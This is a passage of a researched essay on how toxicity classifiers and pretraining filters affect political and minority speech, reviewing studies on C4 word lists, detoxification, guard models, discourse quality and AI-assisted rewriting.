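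Developers have reduced some of these errors. Dixon and colleagues narrowed the gaps in error rates between identity terms, and better instructions helped GPT-4 make fewer mistakes on quotations. Raising the threshold for flagging should not be the first response to a biased classifier, because it requires a platform to accept much more abuse than either of these fixes did.

### How much of this speech is political?

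Few of these studies separate political speech from other speech. A post congratulating a friend on her income should stay up, but removing it does not distort a debate about policy. The 2.2 ratio for African American English therefore does not measure how often a filter removes Black Americans' political arguments. The ratio for political posts could be higher, because they contain more anger and more group names, or lower, if people use less dialect when they write about policy.

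The tests of counterspeech come closer to political debate, because some of the texts answer plainly political claims, such as that feminism divides society or that schools force Islam on children. But more heated subjects did not always produce more errors. GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of replies defending migrants, although migration is one of the most bitterly disputed issues in many democracies.

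Lee's evidence is the most relevant to democratic debate, even though the posts are about neighborhoods rather than elections. Residents who describe how their neighbors treat them give others a reason to change something, and Sanders wanted deliberation to make room for this kind of testimony. A town cannot debate discrimination fairly if the people who experience it are the most likely to have their posts about it removed.

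Efforts to protect such speech can also affect other people's political speech. Vice's *Nextdoor Knows Its Users Are Racist* reports that Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, introduced a notification that detects phrases such as "All Lives Matter" and "Blue Lives Matter" and asks the user to consider editing the post. Many people who write these slogans mean them as political opinions, and a resident who quotes one to criticize it might get the same notification. Users can ignore it and post anyway, so a mistaken flag may briefly annoy them but doesn't keep them out of the discussion.

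## What does toxicity filtering do to a language model?

Developers also filter the text that language models learn from, and mistakes there are harder to notice than on a platform. To find out what a filter did, researchers have to examine the deleted text or compare models trained with and without the filter.

During pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, most of it copied from websites. Developers then teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, a stage called post-training.

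### Deleting, steering and grading

The simplest pretraining filter deletes every web page that contains a word from a list. Some filters check only the page's address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes one that blocks 4.6 million web domains and scores the words in each remaining address by severity. A developer can also score each document's text with a toxicity classifier and drop those above a threshold.

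Developers can steer a trained model away from toxic output. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) sorts the methods into training the model further, controlling its word choice as it writes, and adjusting its internal activity. Developers can also have the model write several answers and show users only the one with the lowest toxicity score.

Researchers use the same classifiers to grade models. They often take sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), let a model continue each one 25 times, and count how many openings get at least one continuation that scores above 0.5 on Perspective API. This is a strict measure. If each continuation independently had a 2% chance of scoring that high, the chance that at least one of the 25 would do so is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

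### What developers disclose

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models, the newest from 2024. The reports on Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Yi-Lightning mentioned a toxicity classifier. Google's report on Gemini referred only to filtering under the company's own policies. Meta detected toxic text for Llama 3 but, instead of removing it, used the information at a later stage. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and an early Claude, did not mention any filtering for harmful content, though the developers may have done some.

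Stranisci and Hardmeier see a decline in openness about filtering. The developers of early models such as BERT mostly trained on sources they trusted, like Wikipedia, and didn't filter for harm. Some later developers published both their filters and their data, but most reports now include only a sentence or two about filtering, which is too little for anyone to repeat the work. OLMo is an exception, since its developers released the full dataset and the filtering code.

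The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is a more recent example of this pattern. It says that Beam's developers removed "not safe for work" content and personal data before training, but its section on this filtering does not name a classifier or word list, or say how much text was removed. One report cannot show what other developers do in 2026. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining relies on simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as pages with explicit profanity, but the works it cites for this claim are from 2020.

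### The C4 word list

C4 is a collection of English web pages used to train models such as T5. Its creators started from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Among other steps, they deleted every page containing a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which a search engine originally used to keep such words out of its suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made the same way but without the word list.

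The list reduced the number of documents in the collection by 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The deleted documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for the rest. A long document is more likely to contain a banned word, and a single one is enough to delete it. The list could delete a long essay on rent control for quoting one obscene remark by a landlord.

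Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Such documents may also contain abuse, so the other 69% were not necessarily all mistakes. When the researchers read 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some concerned same-sex marriage, including discussions by legislators, so the list had removed some political debate.

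The list also removed some dialects far more often than others. It removed 42% of the documents that a statistical model classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classified as White-aligned English. These rates include pages that a developer would have good reason to remove, such as pornography. The model was trained to identify dialects in tweets, so it may have misclassified some web pages. Still, a sevenfold difference is too large to dismiss, and Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using word lists to filter web text.

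### Seven filters on the same web pages

Word lists and classifiers can have very different effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, each with about 103,000 English documents. They used software to find people's names and matched them to Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database, to learn each person's gender and origin. They found about 128,000 mentions per sample, two-thirds of them of Western men. The researchers use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and for minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

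The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Open-source classifier profanity-check, threshold 0.8 | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
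| FastText classifier trained on Jigsaw data | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The C4 list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men. Pornography is part of the reason, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed. The second list's five most frequent matches included the harmless phrase "married to".

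The two filters in the last rows screen for quality rather than harm, removing documents that don't resemble those in a trusted collection. They deleted far more than the other filters but left most of the toxic text in place. The Wikipedia filter kept about nine-tenths of the sentences that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged, and the Reddit filter kept 69%.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers all affected women most. For Perspective API, however, they found a difference of only 0.02 percentage points for Western women and none for post-colonial women. The filter removed about six mentions of post-colonial women per sample, too few to reveal a difference between groups.

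In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, filtering with Perspective API at a threshold of 0.8 removed about one in 900 mentions of the four groups, at nearly the same rate for each. A filter this mild is unlikely to make any of these groups much rarer in a general collection of web pages. This weakens Hartmann and colleagues' claim that developers who filter with Perspective API disproportionately remove African American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs from training text. Their claim is plausible, because the classifier has wrongly flagged such texts on platforms, but the study they cite for it did not test a pretraining filter.

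This result does not rule out harm from stricter filters. Developers can set a much lower threshold for removing text. They also often delete whole documents, while the word lists and toxicity classifiers in this test removed only individual sentences.

Counting named people also misses a great deal, because it covers only people with a Wikipedia entry and measures text about groups, not text by them. The count would miss a tenant who writes in African American English about an unnamed landlord. It would also miss the first section's identity sentence, in which a gay Black man says he teaches at the local school, and the bus sentence, which condemns a stranger's racist remark. A filter could delete every sentence like these without changing any number in the table.

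### What a filtered model does worse

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models on text filtered with Perspective API. Their standard model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4. For three other versions, they removed documents with toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. These thresholds are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that the researchers consider advisable for moderation, so the filtering also removed documents that the classifier rated as probably harmless.

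They compared this approach with an output filter, which sampled up to four texts from the standard model and accepted the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of 25 outputs scored above 0.5 on Perspective API.

| Model | Toxic opening | Harmless opening | No opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Trained only on documents up to 0.05 | 41% | 17% | 4% |
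| Standard, with output filter | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| Both measures | 8% | 1% | 1% |

The output filter reduced toxicity more than deleting 78% of the training documents did. Human raters confirmed that these measures made the outputs less toxic.

Welbl and colleagues measured the drawbacks of filtering using loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the loss for that token is −ln(p), and the loss for a text is the average over its tokens. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

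The strictest filter made the model much worse at predicting the kind of text that was filtered out. For documents that Perspective API scored at 0.5 or more, the loss rose from 2.62 to 3.52 (perplexity from 14 to 34). For documents that scored below 0.1, it rose from 2.30 to 2.47 (perplexity from 10 to 12). A developer may welcome this effect when the text is racist abuse, but classifiers also give high scores to some harmless text.

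Filtering also did more damage for some groups than others. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Of the sentences about four American ethnic groups, the standard model best predicted those about Hispanic Americans, but filtering increased the loss most on them. Filtering also made the model worse at predicting African American English by a larger margin than White-aligned English, which the standard model already predicted better.

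Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar effects from steering. They applied four methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model: further training on non-toxic comments, two ways of guiding word choice, and picking the least toxic of ten outputs. All four methods relied on comments that Jigsaw had released with toxicity labels.

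They tested the models on non-toxic tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, so that only the dialect differed. They also used tweets that mentioned minority identities. One steering method, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 for the identity tweets. As they strengthened the other method, GeDi, perplexity for African American English rose from about three times that for White-aligned English to almost 400 times. Such an extreme setting would be useless in a product, but the result shows that stronger steering made the inequality worse.

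Crowd workers then compared the steered models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with the original GPT-2's. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the steered models changed the subject more often after openings in African American English, and their writing quality also fell more. A speaker of the dialect who wanted help with a complaint might have had to rewrite her request in standard English first. Xu and colleagues also cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam, which would be a serious limitation in a political conversation about religion.

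GPT-2 is very weak by 2026 standards, and Xu and colleagues did not test deletion before pretraining. Their study is good evidence that a biased classifier can pass its bias on to the model it steers, but not of how large the effect is in current products.

### Producing toxicity and recognizing it

A model trained on little abusive text may write less abuse but also be worse at recognizing it, which matters if a platform wants to use the model as a moderator. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues measured both effects in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age, sources and filtering of the training text. For this experiment they used C4 without its word-list filter, so they could test that filter separately.

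To measure how well each model recognized toxic text, the researchers trained it further on examples that people had labeled and tested it on other examples from the same datasets. To measure how much toxic text each model produced, they had it continue sentence openings and scored most of the results with Perspective API. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Recognizing toxicity | Producing toxicity |
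|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Any word on the C4 list | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| The least toxic documents (scores below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

Stricter filters reduced the model's ability to produce toxic text and its ability to recognize it, and removing the least toxic documents increased both. At a threshold of 0.7, the model produced about a quarter less toxicity but was only 1.6% worse at recognizing it. The loss of recognition became substantial only at the stricter threshold of 0.3, and came mostly from DynaHate, a set of examples that people had written to fool classifiers. On the hardest part of DynaHate, performance fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The researchers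 trained one model for each filter, so some of the smallest differences may be due to chance.

The table also gives a reason to prefer classifiers to word lists. The C4 word list reduced toxic output about as much as a classifier threshold of 0.7 did, but it removed 21% of the text, compared with 14% for the classifier.

Filtering also made the models slightly worse at answering ordinary questions, by an average of 1.2% at the 0.7 threshold and 2.7% at the 0.3 threshold. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have had less text to learn from, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed a similar amount of text, 16%, improved the answers by 1.0%. Another possible reason is that toxic documents are often useful in other ways. Books, for example, contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources, but also some of the best-written text.

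Longpre and colleagues recommend that, during pretraining, developers prioritize the model's ability to recognize toxicity, since they can reduce toxic output later. But for someone who will use the model without further training, a quarter less toxicity may be worth a small loss of that ability.

### Keeping toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took this recommendation further by adding toxic text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models for each share. Because the amount of C4 text stayed the same, a lack of clean text could not explain the results.

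Their explanation concerns the way a model represents concepts. A model can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept is independent of all the others and 1 if it shares a direction with one of them. In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 concepts, a rare concept became less entangled when the researchers added more examples of it.

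If toxicity is entangled with the concept of politics, steering the model away from toxicity will also steer it away from politics. If the two are well separated, a developer can reduce toxicity and leave politics mostly alone. This example is hypothetical, since Li and colleagues did not examine political concepts.

The larger models behaved as this account predicts. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of each of the model's components. Average accuracy was higher for the model trained on 25% 4chan text than for the one trained on none, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The average gain was small, but more components had very accurate probes, and steering depends on those components.

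Without steering, the models' output became more toxic as the share of 4chan posts in their training data rose. With steering, adding 4chan posts reduced toxicity up to a point, beyond which toxicity rose again. The steered models also balanced low toxicity and general ability better than the other methods the researchers compared. The researchers tested a 25% share only to make sure they had passed the best value, and they do not recommend a share that high.

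Later work partly supports this. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that Li's team and another led by Maini both found that models trained on filtered text and then given safety training were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. But *Deep Ignorance* also found that removing documents related to biological threats gave lasting protection. One plausible reason for the difference is that a model can build an insult from ordinary words but can't easily reconstruct a technical fact it has never seen.

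Other evidence supports filtering. *DATE-LM* (2025) compares three models trained only on harmless examples with versions whose training data included a small share of unsafe ones. On one test, the share of responses that GPT-4o judged unsafe rose from 32.0% to 40.7% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 4.7% to 9.3% for the smaller Pythia-1b. This is compatible with Li's results, because Li's models also became more toxic until they were steered. Keeping toxic text is therefore reasonable only if the developer will correct the model afterwards. People who download the uncorrected version of an open model still get the added toxicity.

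Developers can also target parts of a document instead of filtering out the whole thing. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates which tokens in the training text make a model more toxic and reduces their influence during training. The method cut toxicity by up to a factor of ten. In principle, a model could learn from the rest of a long political essay that contains one slur, but the method still depends on how someone defines toxicity.

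### When the filter also grades the model

Welbl and colleagues filtered their training text with Perspective API because it most closely matched the tool that would grade the models. This is circular, since a model can get a better grade by reproducing the tool's mistakes.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts. Fifty are abusive, 20 politely propose to exclude a minority, and ten are harmless texts about gay life. A classifier flags the abusive texts and the harmless ones about gay life, 60 in all, but misses the polite proposals. The developer filters the training text with this classifier and trains a new model, which writes ten abusive texts, two harmless ones about gay life and still 20 polite proposals. The classifier now flags 12 texts, 80% fewer than before. But the number of texts that are abusive or propose exclusion has fallen from 70 to 30, or by 57%. The 80% figure also includes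 the loss of eight harmless texts about gay life, which is not an improvement.

Perspective API made errors of this kind on real outputs. Among the texts it scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from Welbl's standard model and 30.2% of those from the most heavily filtered one. One of the researchers checked 50 texts and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear. When the team combined strong measures against toxicity, human raters judged most of the texts scoring above 0.75 not toxic at all. A description of a beer with "a hint of spiciness" scored 0.90.

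The automatic toxicity scores were also unreliable across dialects. The filtered model produced at least one high-scoring text for 22% of prompts in African American English, compared with 14% of prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters found no such gap in a smaller sample, so a developer who trusted the scores might have filtered even more strictly to close it.

Hartmann and colleagues describe a longer loop, in which researchers used Perspective API's scores as training labels for new systems and then graded those systems with Perspective API. They argue that this hides the API's errors in both training and evaluation. The concern is fair, though the human ratings show that much of the measured improvement can still be real.

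Using a different classifier as the grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Welbl's team used a separate classifier for its output filter to avoid this problem, but trained it on comments that people had labeled for Jigsaw, so it may have learned some of the same errors. Longpre and colleagues measured recognition against human labels, but they measured most of the fall in toxic output with the same tool they had used for filtering, so the true tradeoff may be less favorable than it appears in their table.

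### Angry political speech

None of these studies tests whether filtering makes a model worse at understanding or voicing angry political disagreement. The idea that it does is an inference from other findings: the C4 word list removed some legal and political documents, filtered models were worst at predicting text with high toxicity scores, and angry political speech often gets high scores.

Welbl and colleagues give an example of this concern. They gave two models an opening about "the 99%", a protest slogan for everyone but the very rich. The standard model continued it with a prediction that these people would be the losers, which scored 0.71 for toxicity. The filtered model's continuation, that they would be able to get the Apple Watch, scored 0.08 but lost the political complaint. One example chosen by the researchers cannot show how often this happens.

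There are also reasons to doubt that the effect is large today. The filtered models in these experiments had about 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and a mild filter leaves plenty of political anger in a large collection of web pages. If a current chatbot turns a tenant's furious letter to the council into a polite one, post-training may be a more likely cause than filtering. The effect of post-training would be easier to correct, because a model that has learned how angry people argue can still write that way when its developer allows it.

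Loss alone cannot show whether a filtered model would still write a furious letter. Suppose that an output filter accepts such a letter with probability ε. Filtering then leaves the letter with at least ε times its original probability, so the loss per token on a letter of n tokens rises by at most −ln(ε) ÷ n. If the filter accepts a 1,000-token letter only once in 100 million attempts, the model would almost never write it, but the loss per token would rise by at most 18.4 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.018. That is a tenth of the increase that Welbl's strictest training filter caused even for the mildest documents.

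A direct test would need two models that differ only in whether toxicity filtering was used. Researchers could give both models angry political comments and calm versions of the same comments, and check whether the filtered model more often misunderstood the angry ones. They could also ask both models for an angry letter about a housing policy, and have people who don't know which model wrote which letter judge whether each one conveyed the complaint and the anger.

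## What could replace a single toxicity score?

Websites that use Perspective API will need another tool from January 2027. The easiest substitute is the free classifier Detoxify, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that it was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent. Site operators who care more about equal standing than manners have to measure something else, or help people write differently.

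### Written rules

A guard model is a language model that judges text against a written policy. The site's staff write the policy in ordinary language, describing what they forbid and allow, and the model reads it together with each comment. To change the rules, the staff edit the policy, whereas with a toxicity classifier they would have to collect new labels and retrain it.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to write a policy for one such model, which anyone can download. It recommends four parts, including short examples of content that breaks the policy and content that doesn't. The invented policy below follows that plan for a forum that tolerates anger but not exclusion.

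| Part | What the forum's policy might say |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Give one answer for tone and one for intolerance, and name the rule behind each. |
| Definitions | Intolerance means denying people equal standing or rights, or seeking to exclude them, in whatever tone. |
| Criteria | Intolerant: proposing to take the vote from members of a religion. Not intolerant: swearing at a law, attacking a minister's record, repeating a racist remark to condemn it. |
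| Examples | "It would be wiser if Muslims no longer voted" is intolerant. "It would be wiser if retired committee members no longer voted" is not. |

A threshold on a toxicity score cannot exempt angry criticism in this way, because it treats all text with the same score alike, whatever the reason for the score. Clear wording also helps human users. A reworded guideline made people less likely to silence accounts of discrimination.

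OpenAI advises policy writers to avoid words such as "generally", to say which rule wins when two conflict, and to send ambiguous cases to a person. In its early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 English words) worked best. A forum can state its main rule in that space, but not many of the exceptions that political argument requires.

The model can also explain its decision, so a moderator can tell a commenter which rule she broke. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy.

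To test the model, OpenAI gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger version scored 46.3%, and the general-purpose model GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. A model that judges each of seven policies with 90% accuracy would be right about all seven only 48% of the time (0.9⁷), if its errors are independent. The model had an F1 of 0.83 when it applied OpenAI's internal safety policies to a set of labeled texts the company had released in 2022. OpenAI gives no separate results for political argument.

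OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better than the guard model. The guard model is also too slow and expensive to run on everything on a large platform, so the company uses smaller classifiers to choose which texts to check with its internal version.

That arrangement can still miss most intolerant speech. In the political tweets labeled by Pendzel and colleagues, Perspective API flagged only 18% of the intolerant ones at a threshold of 0.5. If a site sent only the flagged tweets to its guard model, even a perfect guard model would catch at most 18% of the intolerant ones, and a courteous proposal to disenfranchise Muslims would probably never reach it. The site would need a first classifier that looks for intolerance, or a much lower threshold, which would cost more to run.

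### A definition for Congress

Researchers can also use written definitions. In *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media*, Motte (2025) studied what members of Congress gain from offensive tweets. Motte mainly used Perspective API but worried that it might confuse incivility with civil criticism. As a check, Motte had the language model DeepSeek-V3 label 753,806 tweets by House members under a definition written for politics.

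The definition covers disrespectful or aggressive language that breaks the norms of civil political debate, such as insults and vilification. It excludes respectful criticism of any strength, profanity that demeans nobody, and quotations of offensive content that the writer does not endorse. DeepSeek-V3 labeled about 7.3% of the tweets as toxic and found criticism or disagreement in 34.6%. Even if every toxic tweet was also critical, almost four in five critical tweets were not labeled toxic.

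Two research assistants labeled 300 tweets to test the method. They agreed about toxicity on 89% of the tweets, and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with one of them on 92% and with the other on 89%. On the tweets where the assistants agreed, DeepSeek-V3 had a macro-F1 of 0.87 for toxicity, but GPT-4.1 mini scored only 0.70. Both scores leave out the tweets that people found hardest to classify.

Motte's definition separates criticism from contempt, but it is mainly about tone. It counts degrading comments about ideas and policies as toxic, so it would probably flag the policy sentence, which calls a housing policy "complete bullshit". It does not mention rights, so the vote sentence, which politely suggests that Muslims stop voting, might pass as respectful disagreement. The definition suits a study of insults, but a platform that used it to protect equal standing could get both sentences wrong.

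### The same sentence, different verdicts

Even a good policy gives users little certainty if two models apply it differently. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. They built each hateful sentence from "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call to act on it, so they could change the group without changing the rest of the sentence.

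Hateful sentences about "woke people" received an average score of 0.94 from Mistral's moderation service and 0.42 from OpenAI's. For hateful sentences about Christians, the average ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 depending on the system. The systems differed more on groups defined by ideology, class and education than on those defined by race, gender and sexual orientation, so the choice of system matters most for some of the groups that political arguments are about.

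The systems also disagreed about friendly sentences. When a sentence praised people but named them with an anti-Black slur, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored it between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's moderation service scored it below 0.15. Either score is defensible, depending on whether the slur itself counts as the harm or the sentence is judged by its message. Praise for "alt-right members" averaged 0.96 on Mistral's service and 0.00 on GPT-4o. One site could therefore block a post praising a far-right movement while another publishes it.

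Some of this variation comes from how each system uses its scale. OpenAI's service appeared to flag texts above 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.63, so different scores can lead to the same decision. The general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, had no fixed cut-off, and the score at which they called a sentence hateful depended on the group it was about.

Fasching and Lelkes gave the models no definition, to find out what each one counted as hate speech. Their results are a strong argument against asking a model whether a comment is hateful without giving it a definition. The results are weaker evidence against guard models, which receive a definition. The systems Fasching and Lelkes tested are also now several generations old.

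Work from 2026 gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. *xList-Hate* (2026) proposes a checklist in place of a single verdict. It cites research in which language models disagreed markedly about the same content, and concludes that they share no stable notion of hate speech. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) attribute differences between models to the censorship in each system as its provider deploys it, not to safety training alone. If they are right, a site's moderation could change when the model's provider adjusts the system, even if the site's policy stays the same.

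Before choosing a product, a site could give several current models the same policy and the same real comments, and count how often their decisions differ. If they differ often, the choice of supplier largely decides what users may say. High agreement would not prove the models right, because they might all share a mistake.

### Rewarding good discussion

Political scientists can recognize speech worth encouraging with the Discourse Quality Index, whereas guard models flag speech to remove. Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published the index in 2003, based it on Habermas's theory and tried it on a debate in the British House of Commons. Trained coders judge, among other things, how well a speaker justifies her demands and how much respect she shows for the groups a policy is meant to help, for other people's demands and for counterarguments. A speaker who ignores counterarguments gets the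 lowest code on that measure, and one who acknowledges their value gets the highest.

By this standard, a tenant who swears about a housing policy but takes her opponents' objections seriously can score higher than a courteous minister who ignores them. Coders need the whole debate to know what the objections were, which makes the index more informative than a toxicity score but far too laborious for a busy forum. A language model might do the coding, but researchers would have to check it against trained coders. Respect codes can also reward insincere politeness. The vote sentence begins "With great respect to our Muslim neighbours", and a coder who took this at face value could give the speaker credit for it.

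Jigsaw took a similar approach when it added experimental "bridging" attributes to Perspective API. These score a comment for affinity, compassion, curiosity, nuance, personal stories, reasoning and respect, and a site can use them to move comments up the page without deleting any. The score for personal stories partly addresses Young's and Sanders's complaint that deliberation undervalues testimony. Like the toxicity score, though, the bridging scores depend only on a comment's text, and they will become unavailable when the service closes.

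*Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (Seckin, Truong and colleagues, 2025) examines how people respond to a post. The researchers collected 1.4 million Reddit posts from 2021 to 2023, each with five to ten comments, and scored the posts and comments for toxicity with OpenAI's moderation model. About 8% of the posts were toxic, but 53% drew at least one toxic comment, so most of the posts that drew toxic comments were not toxic themselves.

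The researchers trained a model to predict the average toxicity of a post's comments from the post's text. Its predictions correlated with the real averages at 0.70, compared with 0.26 for predictions based only on the post's own toxicity. A second model, trained on people's ratings of 3,556 Wikipedia topics, estimated how controversial each post was. Together, the two models can find posts that people disagree about without abusing each other. These included posts about student loans, marijuana and climate change. Posts about abortion, race and LGBTQ rights tended to draw more hostility.

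Ranking posts this way would keep disagreement visible, whereas ranking them only by low toxicity would favor bland posts. But tone would still be a criterion. Among controversial posts, milder comments were associated with questions (a correlation of −0.44), hedges such as "perhaps" (−0.16) and, very weakly, expressions of gratitude (−0.06). Young and Sanders thought deliberation already favored calm speakers with these manners. The vote sentence also contains a hedge, "I think", which the policy sentence lacks.

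The correlations do not show that adding "perhaps" to a post would have made the comments less toxic. The data also exclude comments that moderators had deleted, which were probably among the worst. Seckin and colleagues measure name-calling, which correlated with more toxic comments (0.36), as the share of proper nouns in a post. A tenant who names the mayor and the company that raised her rent would therefore count as a name-caller. If the ranking model has learned this pattern, it will push down posts that identify who is responsible.

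Ranking posts by the comments they are expected to attract also penalizes people for the hostility of others. One post in the 99th percentile for toxic comments reads, "Hating someone for being gay is a lifestyle choice." It mocks prejudice, but a site that avoided posts likely to attract abuse would show it to fewer people. Seckin and colleagues also suggest using the predictions to warn moderators early, which seems better because moderators could then deal with the abusive comments and leave the post alone.

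### Help with rewriting

Software can also suggest a different wording before the writer sends a message. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired people who disagreed about gun control for online chats. In some pairs, the language model GPT-3 offered one partner rewrites of her messages that restated the other person's point, validated it or put hers more politely. She could send one of them, edit it or keep her own. According to *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan, 2024), people in assisted chats reported better conversations and more democratic reciprocity, which is roughly a willingness to respect opponents and their right to their views. The assistance did not systematically change people's opinions on guns, which is some evidence that it did not work as hidden persuasion.

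The writer consented to each change, but her conversation partner did not choose to receive words written by software and could not tell which ones they were. This matters if civility is a display of respect, as Calhoun argues. Her partner learns less about her from "I see why you feel that way" if she only had to click on it. But she still decided to click, and people also borrow polite phrases from each other.

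Kambhatla and colleagues studied how to make a disagreeing reply sound receptive, meaning open to the other person's view. They had GPT-4 rewrite about 2,000 short Reddit replies in six ways: with hedges, requests for elaboration, acknowledgement, common ground, agreement or gratitude. Crowd workers then compared the rewrites of 75 replies with the originals on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favor the rewrite. Each strategy averaged between 1.5 and 1.7, more than a plain paraphrase or a general request to sound receptive. Replies with higher toxicity scores gained more from the rewriting.

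They tested in several ways whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. According to a model that detects contradictions, fewer than 3% of the rewrites contradicted the original, compared with 5% for the general request. However, the tests could not detect claims that GPT-4 had added. The agreement strategy had the highest average for receptiveness, but it is also the most likely to add claims the writer did not make. One example of the strategy is "I am also a libertarian but I disagree on this". If the writer is not a libertarian, the sentence is false, but the tests would miss it because it doesn't contradict anything she wrote.

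Hedging can also change a claim. Suppose software turns "it's screwing everyone who rents" into "it might be difficult for some renters". The new sentence doesn't contradict the old one, but it covers fewer people, is less certain and blames nobody. Kambhatla and colleagues acknowledge that the most receptive rewrite may not be the most faithful. They left out replies that scored above 0.9 on Perspective API because GPT-4 could rarely rewrite them without significantly changing their meaning, so the method is untested on the comments moderators are most likely to remove.

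The Reddit users had not asked for these rewrites, and nobody posted them. In a real product, Kambhatla and colleagues would let users accept or refuse each suggestion. They also propose that moderators offer rewrites of comments they might otherwise delete. A commenter would probably prefer that to losing her comment without warning, but her consent means less when the alternative is deletion. If the site objects only to her tone, she should be able to post the original.

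Rewriting does little to remove intolerance. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote toxic tweets, some kept their intolerant message in politer words. Similarly, a receptive version of the vote sentence would still mean that Muslims should give up the vote.

### Ten requirements for a successor

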